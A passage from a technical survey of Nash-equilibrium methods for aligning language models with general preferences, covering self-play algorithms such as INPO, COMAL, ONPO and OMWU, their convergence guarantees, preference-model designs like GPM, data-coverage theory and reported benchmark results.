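where y comes from π_t. The exponent averages to zero, since a policy ties with itself. The exponential function curves upwards, so its average is then at least 1 and the right-hand side can't be negative. It is zero only if π_t is already a Nash policy. Every other step takes the policy further away.

In the running example, C is the better reply when the policy leans towards A, B when it leans towards C, and A when it leans towards B. Near the equilibrium, one cycle takes about 55 rounds at η = 1, and the KL distance roughly doubles over that cycle. At η = 0.1, a cycle takes about 550 rounds and the distance grows by only 7 per cent. Smaller steps bring the path closer to a closed circle but never make it spiral in towards the equilibrium.

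A KL penalty to the reference policy makes the trained policy move towards the resting point. At η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the KL distance falls by about 17 per cent a round near that point, whereas without the penalty it grew by 1.3 per cent. However, the resting point is now the regularised Nash policy, which another policy can beat. The methods below either keep this target or try to return to the original one.

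### INPO and the two KL penalties

The simplest approach accepts the regularised target. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the online mirror descent update that Munos and colleagues had compared with Nash-MD:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t))

The same policy maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η − τ) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

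which combines the fixed anchor of online IPO with the moving anchor of SPPO and DNO. The penalty to π_t vanishes once training settles, because π and π_t are then the same, so only the penalty to π_ref affects where training ends. Zhang and colleagues give the two penalties matching purposes, stability for the one to π_t and protection against reward hacking for the one to π_ref.

The contribution of iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) is a way to carry out this update without estimating win rates. SPPO and the regression version of DNO need P(y ≻ π_t) for each response, and getting within 0.1 of it reliably takes more than 100 comparisons. INPO uses the IPO argument instead. For a pair of responses, define

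h_t(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − ητ · log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(y)/π_t(y'))

The exact update makes h_t(y, y') equal to η(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)). If both responses are independent samples from π_t, a single label per pair can stand in for the difference in win rates, and the loss becomes

(h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²

This loss is the ordinary IPO loss with π_t as the behaviour policy when ητ = 1, and IPO with the last policy as the anchor when τ = 0.

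Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds of INPO with shrinking steps, the KL distance from the regularised Nash policy is at most 32C²/(τ²(T+1)). C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, where B bounds the size of log(π/π_ref) during training. With exact updates starting from π_ref, the log-ratios are bounded automatically. Each round multiplies their spread by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ and C is 1. The bound on the KL distance is then four times the one for Nash-MD, but INPO doesn't need samples from a mixture policy.

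A constant step size gives a much better convergence rate. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same update and proves that for η up to τ/(τ² + 0.5), each round multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − ητ/2. In the running example at τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after about 180 rounds, compared with about 80,000 under the Nash-MD bound.

### Moving the reference policy

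Shrinking τ would bring the regularised Nash policy closer to the original Nash policy, but it would also slow convergence. Liu and colleagues instead keep τ fixed and update the reference policy. Their algorithm, COMAL, solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose the same outer loop in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. They call the reference policy a magnet because it attracts the policy being trained during each stage.

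A short calculation shows why this works. Let π_n be the current reference and q the equilibrium of its penalised game, so that q(y) ∝ π_n(y) · exp(P(y ≻ q)/τ). If we take logs, average once under π\* and once under q, and subtract, we get

KL(π\* ‖ q) = KL(π\* ‖ π_n) − KL(q ‖ π_n) − (P(π\* ≻ q) − 1/2)/τ

A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons, so the last term can only reduce the distance. Each new reference is closer to π\* than the old one by at least KL(q ‖ π_n), for any τ.

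With a uniform start and τ = 0.1 in the running example, the KL distance falls from 0.094 to 0.036, 0.015 and 0.007 over three stages. The most successful rival wins 56.7 per cent of comparisons against the uniform policy, and 53.2, 51.2 and 51.5 per cent against the policies after each stage. The proof controls only the KL distance, so the worst-case win rate can rise for a while as the distance falls, as it does slightly in the last stage.

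Neither team proves a convergence rate for the whole process. For a single stage, Wang and colleagues use a theorem on magnetic mirror descent, a 2022 algorithm whose update is the same as INPO's with the step size labelled differently. The theorem gives linear convergence to the regularised Nash policy when the step size is small relative to τ.

In practice, nobody can tell when a language model has solved its current game, so magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) replaces the reference after a preset number of iterations. It also departs from the theory by using the frozen reference as the opponent throughout each stage, which saves memory. The best policy against a fixed opponent π_n, with a penalty for diverging from π_n, is proportional to π_n(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_n)/τ), which is one multiplicative-weights step of size 1/τ. If each stage ran to completion, the practical algorithm would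 therefore reproduce the update that spirals outwards.

Wang and colleagues still found large gains over three rounds of safety training on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. On one set of prompts, the harmfulness score assigned by a separate model fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the starting model's in 51.8, 69.9 and 79.5 per cent of cases after those rounds, with ties counted separately. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a harmfulness score of −4.18 and a win rate of 30.1 per cent, with 54.2 per cent ties. They conclude that a policy can overfit to its opponent much as it can to a reward model.

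Keeping the reference fixed also did worse in their tests, and they take this as confirmation of the theory. A simpler explanation is that a moving reference lets the policy get further from the starting model, and that alone could improve safety scores, whether or not the policy comes closer to a Nash policy.

### Looking one step ahead

Plain self-play is always one move late, because each policy is a reply to an opponent that has already changed. Optimistic methods predict the change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, call their version optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO). It keeps an auxiliary policy, but if we eliminate that policy the update is

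π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η[2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

The term in brackets is the latest win rate plus its change since the previous round. In the running example at η = 1, adding this change turns growth of 1.3 per cent a round into a fall of 1.3 per cent a round, without any penalty for moving away from π_ref.

ONPO outputs its last policy, but its theorem covers only the average policy. After T iterations, the average policy's duality gap is at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. Earlier self-play methods had a gap of order 1/√T.

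Zhang and colleagues leave out the penalty for moving away from π_ref because it would prevent a cancellation in their proof. They argue that it is also unnecessary, since the penalty for moving away from the previous policy already keeps training stable. This is reasonable for a few rounds, but as with SPPO and DNO, penalizing each step does not limit how far the policy can move from π_ref over many rounds.

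In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (December 2025), Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove that the last policy converges under optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), a 2018 algorithm whose exact form is the same as ONPO's. After a burn-in period, the KL distance of the auxiliary policy from a Nash policy of the original game shrinks by a constant factor each round. The theorem requires that some Nash policy gives every response positive probability and that ηL is below one half, where L is the largest margin by which one response beats another (0.3 in the running example).

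An earlier proof, from 2020, needed a unique Nash policy, and its constants grew exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in that policy. In the new theorem they grow only polynomially, though still fast, since the burn-in bound contains 1/ε⁶. In the running example at η = 1, the formula gives about 130,000 rounds, apart from an unspecified constant. Chen and colleagues say that neither part of their analysis is tight. However, some dependence on the particular game is unavoidable, because a 2024 result shows that the last policy of OMWU can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions.

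Extragradient methods replace the prediction with a trial step. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* and Nash Mirror Prox, the algorithm that Tiapkin and colleagues developed, both do this in the penalised game:

π_mid(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_mid))

The first line is INPO's update. Training then goes back to π_t and updates it against π_mid, which serves only as an opponent. This requires a second set of comparisons in each round. OMWU avoids the second set by reusing the comparisons from the previous round.

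The trial step is useful when τ is chosen to be small to approach the original Nash policy. INPO's constant-step guarantee requires η to shrink with τ, so the progress per round is of order τ². With a trial step, η can stay fixed and the progress is of order τ. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of rounds needed for a duality gap of δ grows like 1/δ² for MPO, 1/δ for EGPO, and only log(1/δ) for OMWU.

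| method | target | policy covered | rate | main conditions, besides exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | regularised Nash policy | last | KL distance of order 1/T | bounded log-ratios to π_ref |
| MPO and COMAL, one stage | regularised Nash policy | last | linear | step small relative to τ |
| MPO, all stages | original Nash policy | last | none proved by Wang and colleagues | each stage nearly solved |
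| COMAL, all stages | original Nash policy | last | none proved | each stage solved, and a Nash policy that uses every response |
| ONPO | original Nash policy | average | duality gap of order 1/T | η at most 1/2 |
| EGPO | regularised Nash policy | last | linear | small enough fixed step |
| Nash Mirror Prox | regularised Nash policy | last | linear | small enough fixed step |
| OMWU | original Nash policy | last | linear after burn-in | ηL below 1/2, and a Nash policy that uses every response |

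### How cyclic the preferences are

Most of these rates depend on the largest margin in the preference table, but a large margin doesn't by itself make self-play cycle, since one answer may simply be much better than another. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) approximates each margin P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 by a difference of scores, r(y) − r(y'), and chooses the scores that minimize the largest error. That minimized error, δ_c, measures the part of the preferences that no set of scores can explain.

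In the running example, the best scores leave an error of 7/30, or 0.233, in each of the three contests. This is not far below the largest margin, 0.3, because the example is strongly cyclic. The error is much smaller relative to the margins when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with small reward differences, because the margins are then proportional to those differences and δ_c is at most proportional to their cubes.

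Koriyama and Liang analyse an alternating version of the game, in which the opponent gives its exact penalised best reply and the policy then takes a damped step against it. They prove that for any step size η up to τ/δ_c², each round divides the KL distance from the regularised Nash policy by at least 1 + ητ. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the largest such step cuts the distance by at least 16 per cent a round, compared with 10 per cent if the largest margin replaces δ_c in the formula. Developers would need δ_c to choose the best step. They can estimate it, but it would be hard to compute exactly for text.

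The analysis also shows that the penalty to the last policy is unnecessary if τ is larger than δ_c. The two players can then keep giving their best penalised replies, and the total variation distance between the policy and the equilibrium (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses) shrinks to (δ_c/τ)² times its previous value each round. The running example needs τ above 0.233. The summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008, so the condition would hold there only if the margins were within 0.8 percentage points of a difference of scores.

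Dropping the penalty makes sampling easier because each best reply only reweights π_ref, whereas a damped step starts from a geometric mixture like Nash-MD's. INPO trains on samples from π_t instead of the mixture, so it follows the update only approximately.

Koriyama and Liang also examine what each successive round contributes when preferences are nearly transitive. The first undamped reply to π_ref is close to the RLHF solution that uses each response's average margin against π_ref as its reward. The second adds a correction for the cyclic part, and later rounds make changes of a smaller order. If preferences in practice are only weakly cyclic, two rounds may provide most of the benefit of solving the game.

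### Where the assumptions fail for neural networks

Every theorem in the table assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately and that each update is exact. A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses and prompts, and a finite number of gradient steps only approximates the update. Sharing parameters also removes the concavity these proofs rely on, which is why Tiapkin and colleagues needed a minimum τ for plain self-play with trainable policies.

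Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters on randomly generated games, with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for small neural networks. OMWU converged linearly in the tabular games, and with neural networks it did better than the other methods. EGPO and penalised mirror descent levelled off at a gap that depended on τ, as the theory predicts.

SPPO, MPO and ONPO didn't converge, even after an extensive search over settings. These methods solve a regression in every round, and Chen and colleagues allowed ten gradient steps for each regression. ONPO's failure is the most informative because its exact update is the same as OMWU's. In practice, OMWU took one gradient step per round, while ONPO tried to solve a regression and stopped early. More steps per regression might have helped, but the three methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. Chen and colleagues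 didn't have the computing resources to try OMWU on a language model.

COMAL and the OMWU theorem both rely on a Nash policy that gives every response some probability, a condition that is a worse fit for language. It implies that every response wins half its comparisons against that policy. A language model gives some tiny probability to any string of words, including gibberish, and gibberish doesn't win half its comparisons against good answers. The calculation for a moving reference doesn't need this condition, as long as the reference gives some probability to every response that π\* uses, so COMAL's approach may be sounder than its theorem suggests.

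The language-model experiments depart from the theory in two further ways. ONPO's theorem requires η to be at most 1/2, but its experiments used values from about 67 to 200. INPO and ONPO generate eight responses to each prompt and train on the winner and loser of a small tournament. Their loss uses a single label in place of a difference in win rates, which is valid when the two responses are independent samples from π_t. The winner and loser are not independent samples, so minimizing the loss no longer gives the exact update.

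### Results with language models

INPO and ONPO have the most comparable results, because their teams overlap and used the same 8-billion-parameter preference model. Each table cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| training | INPO paper, Llama-3-8B | ONPO paper, Llama-3-8B | ONPO paper, Mistral-7B |
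|---|---|---|---|
| repeated DPO | 28.5 / 29.6 | 28.3 / 31.9 | 32.0 / 22.2 |
| SPPO | 32.8 / 29.2 | 38.5 / 32.9 | 33.1 / 24.5 |
| INPO | 42.6 / 37.8 | 44.2 / 37.0 | 35.3 / 25.3 |
| ONPO | – | 48.6 / 36.4 | 42.8 / 29.7 |

The starting Llama model scored 16.0 and 10.2, so all the methods improved it greatly. INPO's lead over repeated DPO is large in both Llama columns. Its lead over SPPO on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 9.8 points in the first column to 5.7 in the second, mostly because SPPO did better when the team reran it with different prompts. So differences of a few points between methods may reflect the set-up more than the algorithm.

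Two further tests suggest that INPO's gains have little to do with equilibria. In the first, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't represent cyclic preferences. INPO still scored 37.6 and 34.7, higher than SPPO scored with the preference model in the same paper. In the second, they set τ to zero, which removes the penalty for moving away from π_ref, so the proof that the last policy converges no longer applies. The scores fell only from 42.6 to 41.6 and from 37.8 to 36.5. But training lasted three rounds, too few for a policy to complete a cycle or drift far, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty would matter in longer runs.

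ONPO's advantage is also hard to attribute to its prediction step. In every round, it fits an auxiliary policy and then, starting from that policy, fits the next one to the same comparisons. That moves the model further per round than a single fit at the same η. Zhang and colleagues show that ONPO beats the best baseline at each η they tried on Mistral, but they don't report INPO with twice the training on each batch.

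In the longest runs, Liu and colleagues used COMAL to train Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, for up to 42 iterations, with INPO as the solver inside each stage. They report that COMAL won more than half its comparisons against DPO, repeated IPO and INPO. In their synthetic game with three responses, only COMAL's last policy reached the Nash policy. MPO's results were weaker on general ability than on safety. Four rounds of MPO on Llama-3-8B raised the average over six difficult benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95.

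### Other divergences

The methods described so far penalise the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is large when the policy generates text that the reference model rarely generates. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the policy no longer generates text that the reference model generates. Regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO), which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds either divergence, or a mixture of the two, to the SPPO loss as a penalty.

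We can work out what the choice does to diversity. With the reverse penalty, a response's probability at equilibrium can fall to exp(−1/τ) of its reference value, which is about one part in 22,000 at τ = 0.1. With the forward penalty, the equilibrium has the form

π(y) = τ · π_ref(y) / (λ − P(y ≻ π))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. λ is at most 1 + τ, so every response keeps at least τ/(1 + τ) of its reference probability, or one eleventh at τ = 0.1. The forward penalty therefore preserves far more of the reference model's variety, including its bad answers.

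In Tang and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the forward penalty made responses shorter, while the reverse penalty raised the raw win rate more. A mixture of the two raised SPPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.53 to 35.44 per cent, and regularisation also made the responses more diverse. The shorter responses are consistent with the formula. If the preference model favours long answers, training shifts probability towards them, and the forward penalty grows as the shorter answers that the reference model would write become less likely.

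### More than two players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent is a poor model of a varied population of raters. In their method, MNPO, each of n policies competes against all the others:

π_i^{(t+1)}(y) ∝ [geometric mean of the other policies at round t](y) · exp(η · [average win rate of y against them])

If the players share one preference model and start from the same policy, they stay identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy and the average win rate is P(y ≻ π_t), so the update is plain multiplicative weights and the extra players have no effect. As before, the guarantee covers only the average policy, with an error of order 1/√T, and the last policy can spiral outwards.

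The practical version of MNPO uses the model's own earlier versions as the other players. Its loss compares pairs of responses from the current policy and includes the older policies only through their log-probabilities, so they act as extra anchors rather than opponents. This effectively extends INPO's two anchors to a weighted set of past policies, which may well make training smoother.

A second version gives each player its own preference model, for example one for helpfulness and another for safety. The game is then no longer constant-sum, so the minimax argument doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for this case. A Nash equilibrium would still mean that no player could gain by changing only its own policy, but it wouldn't guarantee any player a win rate of one half.

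Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The version with past policies scored 57.27 on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.26 on Arena-Hard, against 56.09 and 48.03 for INPO. The 1.2-point difference on AlpacaEval 2 is small for a test with 805 questions. With three different preference sources, the best AlpacaEval 2 score was 59.64. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, MNPO solved one (3.33 per cent) and the baselines solved none.

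All the training preferences came from scalar reward models, so no single source could contain a cycle. Any gain from training on one source must therefore come from something other than handling intransitive preferences. Combining three sources could create a cycle, as combining the preferences of individually consistent raters can, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether it did.

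## Learning the preference model from limited data (from 2024)

All the algorithms so far take P(y ≻ y') as given. In practice, developers have to estimate it from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy that no rival beats under the estimated preferences may still lose to one under the true preferences. If every estimated probability is within ε of the true one, the Nash policy of the estimated game wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against any rival. But no model is that accurate on every pair of texts, so it matters which errors do harm.

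### Pairwise judges and their cost

The most direct preference model is a pairwise judge, a prompted or trained language model that takes two responses as input together. Munos and colleagues trained theirs with a prompt to choose the better of two summaries. PairRM, the judge in the SPPO experiments, takes the prompt and both responses as one input and uses an extra output layer to predict which response is better.

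Such a judge can represent any cycle, but its prediction depends on the order of the responses. It might give y a 70 per cent chance of winning when y comes first, and y' a 60 per cent chance when y' comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect. Averaging the predictions from both orders removes it, giving y a 55 per cent chance in this example, but takes twice the compute.

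Comparing K responses with one another already takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five responses and 2,016 for 64, while a reward model scores each response once. The number of comparisons may matter less for training, since SPPO did almost as well when it estimated win rates from two samples as from five. It matters more when a judge chooses among many candidate answers to the same prompt.

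### Responses as vectors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference embedding model (GPM) that also reads each response only once. It outputs a vector v(y) instead of a number, and the preference comes from a product of two vectors:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(s), where s = ⟨R v(y), v(y')⟩

The matrix R is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses changes the sign of s, and the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1. Once the model has produced the K vectors, each comparison is a multiplication, so the compute-heavy part of the work grows in proportion to K.

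In two dimensions, R is a quarter turn, so for vectors of length 1, s is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from y to y'. A response beats everything in the half-circle anticlockwise from it and loses to everything in the half-circle clockwise from it, so responses spaced round the whole circle form a cycle. The running example fits exactly if we put A at 0 degrees, B at 98.4 and C at 196.8, and multiply the sine by 1.40. Then s = 1.39 for A against B and for B against C, so A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8. The remaining 163.2 degrees from C round to A give s = 0.41, so C beats A with probability 0.6.

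Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r(y), 1), so s is r(y) − r(y'). These vectors all end on a straight line to one side of the centre, so they can't surround it and form a cycle. With more than two dimensions, s is a sum of two-dimensional scores, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k dimensions are enough for any table of preferences among k responses. In practice they used between two and eight dimensions.

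Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cyclic preferences they built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They changed the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness and C beat A on helpfulness. On four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent right. A scalar reward can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so three of the reward model's four results were close to the best possible, although Zhang and colleagues liken the model to random guessing. The experiment shows that GPM can represent cycles, but it is not evidence that raters have cyclic preferences, because changing the criterion created these cycles.

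RewardBench is a more ordinary test of whether a model prefers the better of two responses. After training on the same 80,000 or so pairs, GPM scored 82.29 per cent with Gemma-2B as the base model, against 74.85 for Bradley–Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.90 and 90.56. Both GPM figures are for the best of four embedding sizes. The ability to represent cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, since a scalar reward can order any single pair correctly. The extra embedding dimensions may have made a small model easier to fit.

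It is also unclear whether GPM trains better policies. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each kind of judge. GPM gave higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but lower length-controlled win rates, at 36.06 against 40.01 per cent with the 2-billion-parameter judges and 39.45 against 42.55 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter ones. The GPM policies' answers were 17 and 22 per cent longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising comprehensive answers, but a judge with a stronger bias towards length would produce the same pattern.

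### Separating the ranking from the cycle

In May 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, added a scalar reward to the embedding:

s = r(y) − r(y') + ⟨R v(y), v(y')⟩

The first two terms are meant to capture an overall ranking, and the last term any cyclic preferences. In theory the split is unique, with r(y) equal to the average score of y against all the responses and a remainder that averages to zero for each response. In the running example, the average scores of A, B and C are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the original scores leaves 1.06 in each of the three contests, as in an even game of rock-paper-scissors. Like the Borda count, the split depends on the mix of responses in the average.

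Huang and colleagues argue that GPM alone has trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. This is true in two dimensions, because the cycle must surround the centre and a response can beat only responses in one half-circle. They also claim that some cycles make such a response impossible to represent in any number of dimensions, but their proof fixes the cycle's vectors before adding the new response. With four dimensions, the same cycle fits on one circle, and the second circle can be used to place the new response above the others. The better argument for a separate ranking term is therefore that it makes these preferences easier to learn. In their tests on synthetic data, the combined model learned to recognise the dominant response faster.

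On RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses, the combined model scored 57.63 per cent with Gemma-2B, against 56.40 for the better GPM and 55.93 for Bradley–Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 70.95, 70.08 and 70.10 respectively, so GPM's earlier advantage over Bradley–Terry had largely disappeared. Differences of this size are hard to interpret. Removing the constraint that vectors have length 1 raised the score of the larger Llama version from 70.67 to 71.25, although Huang and colleagues had included the constraint to make the split work. The split also requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model the average was about half the length of a single vector, so the "cyclic" term probably contained part of the ranking.

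The most informative experiment varied the weights of the ranking and the cyclic part during SPPO training. In round t, Huang and colleagues multiplied the ranking by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.90 per cent for λ = 1, 40.62 with fixed weights (λ = 0) and 38.66 for λ = −1. They see the λ = 1 schedule as a curriculum that teaches general quality first and subtler preferences later. But the policy did better when the cyclic part counted for less throughout training. With λ = 1, its weight was 0 in the first of the three rounds and only 0.42 in the last, when the ranking had a weight of 1.58.

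### Why the data must cover the opponents

A fixed dataset limits what any form of preference model can learn. A Nash policy's responses must be preferred at least half the time against every rival policy, so the data must compare its responses with theirs. Qiwen Cui and Simon Du proved in 2022 that, without such comparisons, no algorithm can reliably solve a two-player zero-sum game from a fixed dataset.

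The requirement is called unilateral coverage because only one of the two players departs from the Nash policy. The data don't need to cover comparisons between two alternatives to that policy. For example, if one of 1,000 responses beats all the others, the data only have to cover the 999 pairs that include it, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) measures how well the data cover a given pair of responses. It divides the squared disagreement between two candidate preference models on that pair by their average squared disagreement on the data. The largest ratio that any two candidates produce shows how wrong a model can be about the pair while still fitting the data well. If the model is a table with a separate probability for each pair, this ratio is one over the pair's share of the data, so a pair that makes up 2 per cent of the comparisons has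 a ratio of 50. The coverage constant C is the highest average ratio that any rival policy can produce when its responses are compared with the equilibrium policy's.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye et al., 2024) proved that unilateral coverage is enough in the KL-penalised game. Its offline method is pessimistic, lowering the fitted preferences until they are very probably below the true ones, so that a policy gets no credit for wins the data don't support. With n comparisons, the duality gap is of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data.

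### How the KL penalty softens errors

Zhang, Chen and Jiang improve the rate to 1/n without using pessimism. Their method fits a model P̂ by least squares and solves the penalised game as if P̂ were correct. The improvement comes entirely from the analysis, which makes better use of the penalty.

For a single prompt and two identical players, the argument is short. Let π̂ be the equilibrium under P̂ and π\* the equilibrium under the true P. We take logs of the two equilibrium conditions, subtract one from the other, average the result under π̂ and under π\*, and subtract again. This gives

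KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) + KL(π\* ‖ π̂) = (1/τ) · Σ_y [π̂(y) − π\*(y)] · [P̂(y ≻ π\*) − P(y ≻ π\*)]

The right-hand side contains only errors in win rates against π\*. The other errors cancel because P̂ is antisymmetric, so the data needn't cover comparisons between two rival policies.

If the errors in those win rates are at most ε, the formula implies that the probabilities in π̂ and π\* differ by at most ε/τ in total. The penalised payoff is flat at the equilibrium, so a small departure lowers the payoff only by an amount proportional to the square of the departure. The best rival's gain against π̂ is therefore of order ε²(1/τ + 1/τ³). With least squares, the average squared error shrinks like 1/n, and the rival's gain shrinks with it.

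The full theorem assumes that the true preferences match one of N candidate models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

duality gap of π̂ ≤ constant · (1/τ + 1/τ³) · C · log(N/δ) / n

To see the effect of squaring in the running example, suppose the judge is wrong about A against B, where the true probability is 0.8, and right about the other two contests. The table shows how many percentage points the best rival gains over an even result.

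| estimated P(A ≻ B) | no penalty | τ = 0.1, penalties included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Halving the judge's error roughly halves the rival's gain when there is no penalty, but cuts it to about a fifth when there is one. However, the last column measures the gain in the penalised game, so it leaves out the distance between the regularised Nash policy and the original one, which more data can't reduce.

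The theorem is also weak when τ is small. The factor 1/τ + 1/τ³ is about 1,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 2 million at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their summarisation experiment. The constant C could also be very large for text, since the possible rivals include every policy that generates only text π_ref could generate.

Nobody can solve the game exactly for a language model, so Zhang, Chen and Jiang also analyse self-play on the fitted model. After T rounds of online mirror descent, the last policy has the same guarantee with an added error term of order 1/(τ√T).

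### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers who can ask for new comparisons during training don't have to rely on the coverage of an old dataset. Theorists judge such online methods by their regret, the sum of the current policy's gaps over T rounds. Ye and colleagues also proposed an online method, in which a second policy explores where the preference model is uncertain. Its regret is of order √T, so the average gap falls like 1/√T.

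*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) obtains a much lower regret for a model closely related to GPM. Each response has a known vector of d features, φ(y), and P(y ≻ y') is σ(φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y')) for an unknown skew-symmetric matrix Θ. In each round, the algorithm estimates Θ from the comparisons so far and solves the penalised game for that estimate. It then compares a response from the solution with one from a separate exploration policy.

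The main assumption is that the exploration policy's features vary in every direction. Let c be the average squared size of its features along the direction where this is smallest. With high probability and for large enough T, leaving out constants,

regret ≤ min{ d⁴(log T)² / (τc), d²√T · log T / √c }

The first bound is better in long runs with a substantial penalty. As τ approaches zero, it becomes useless and the second bound, with the usual √T rate, is better. The proof again shows that the gap is at most proportional to the squared estimation error. This step requires only a penalty with enough curvature (strong convexity), so Lee and colleagues conclude that fast rates aren't specific to the KL divergence. Their result is more useful for the dependence on T than for numerical values, because 1/c is at least d, so the first bound grows at least as fast as d⁵, and language models have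 thousands of features.

The exploration policy is essential to this guarantee, but most self-play methods don't have one. INPO, for example, compares only samples from its current policy. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game where this fails. With n samples per round, INPO's gap stays above a fixed level for all T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

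4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4τ))

At τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.1, that allows for more than 900 billion samples. The penalised equilibrium can multiply the odds of a response by as much as exp(1/τ), so a response that π_ref almost never generates can still be important. If the policy's samples are only compared with each other, training may never find that response.

Nan and colleagues add an explorer to INPO's update to get exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO). The explorer looks for responses on which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative, relative to how well the existing comparisons have resolved that difference. Another term rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which prevents large changes to the policy. ENPO's regret has no exponential dependence on 1/τ, but the number of samples per round must grow during training. A second version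 uses an exact game solver and has regret at most of order D log(TN/δ)/τ, where D measures the complexity of the N candidate preference models.

For language models, they use DENPO, an approximation that takes less compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and repeated every run three times. At the default step size, INPO had a length-controlled win rate of 45.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and DENPO had 44.3. With steps eight times as large, INPO fell to 26.8, below the starting model's 28.6, while DENPO rose to 47.9. On Arena-Hard, the best DENPO setting scored 55.1 and the best INPO setting scored 50.8.

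These results show that DENPO tolerates large steps, but they don't separate the effect of the explorer from that of the stabilising term, which would be the more obvious cause of this tolerance. The feedback also came from a scalar reward model, so the preferences had no cycles. The explorer's ability to find dangerous opponents in a cyclic game therefore remains untested.

### When the judge is wrong

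Better coverage doesn't correct a judge's systematic mistakes, some of which harm self-play more than others. Suppose two responses differ by a single comma, and the judge gives the first a 99 per cent chance of being better. With η = 1,000, as in the SPPO experiments, a win rate of 0.99 gives a target log-ratio of 490, and a win rate of 0.01 gives −490. The loss pushes the network to make the first response vastly more likely and the second vastly less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters for both, it can hardly do this without disturbing all its other outputs.

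S-SPPO, a variant of SPPO from June 2026, attributes the degeneration of self-play training to confident verdicts between near-identical responses. These verdicts are likely to become more common during training, because the policy's samples become more alike as it concentrates on fewer answers. A correction has to bring the verdict closer to 50 per cent as the responses become more similar. Embedding models do this automatically if similar texts get similar vectors. In the running example, two responses five degrees apart on the circle would have probabilities of 53 and 47 per cent. A judge that reads both responses together is not constrained in this way.

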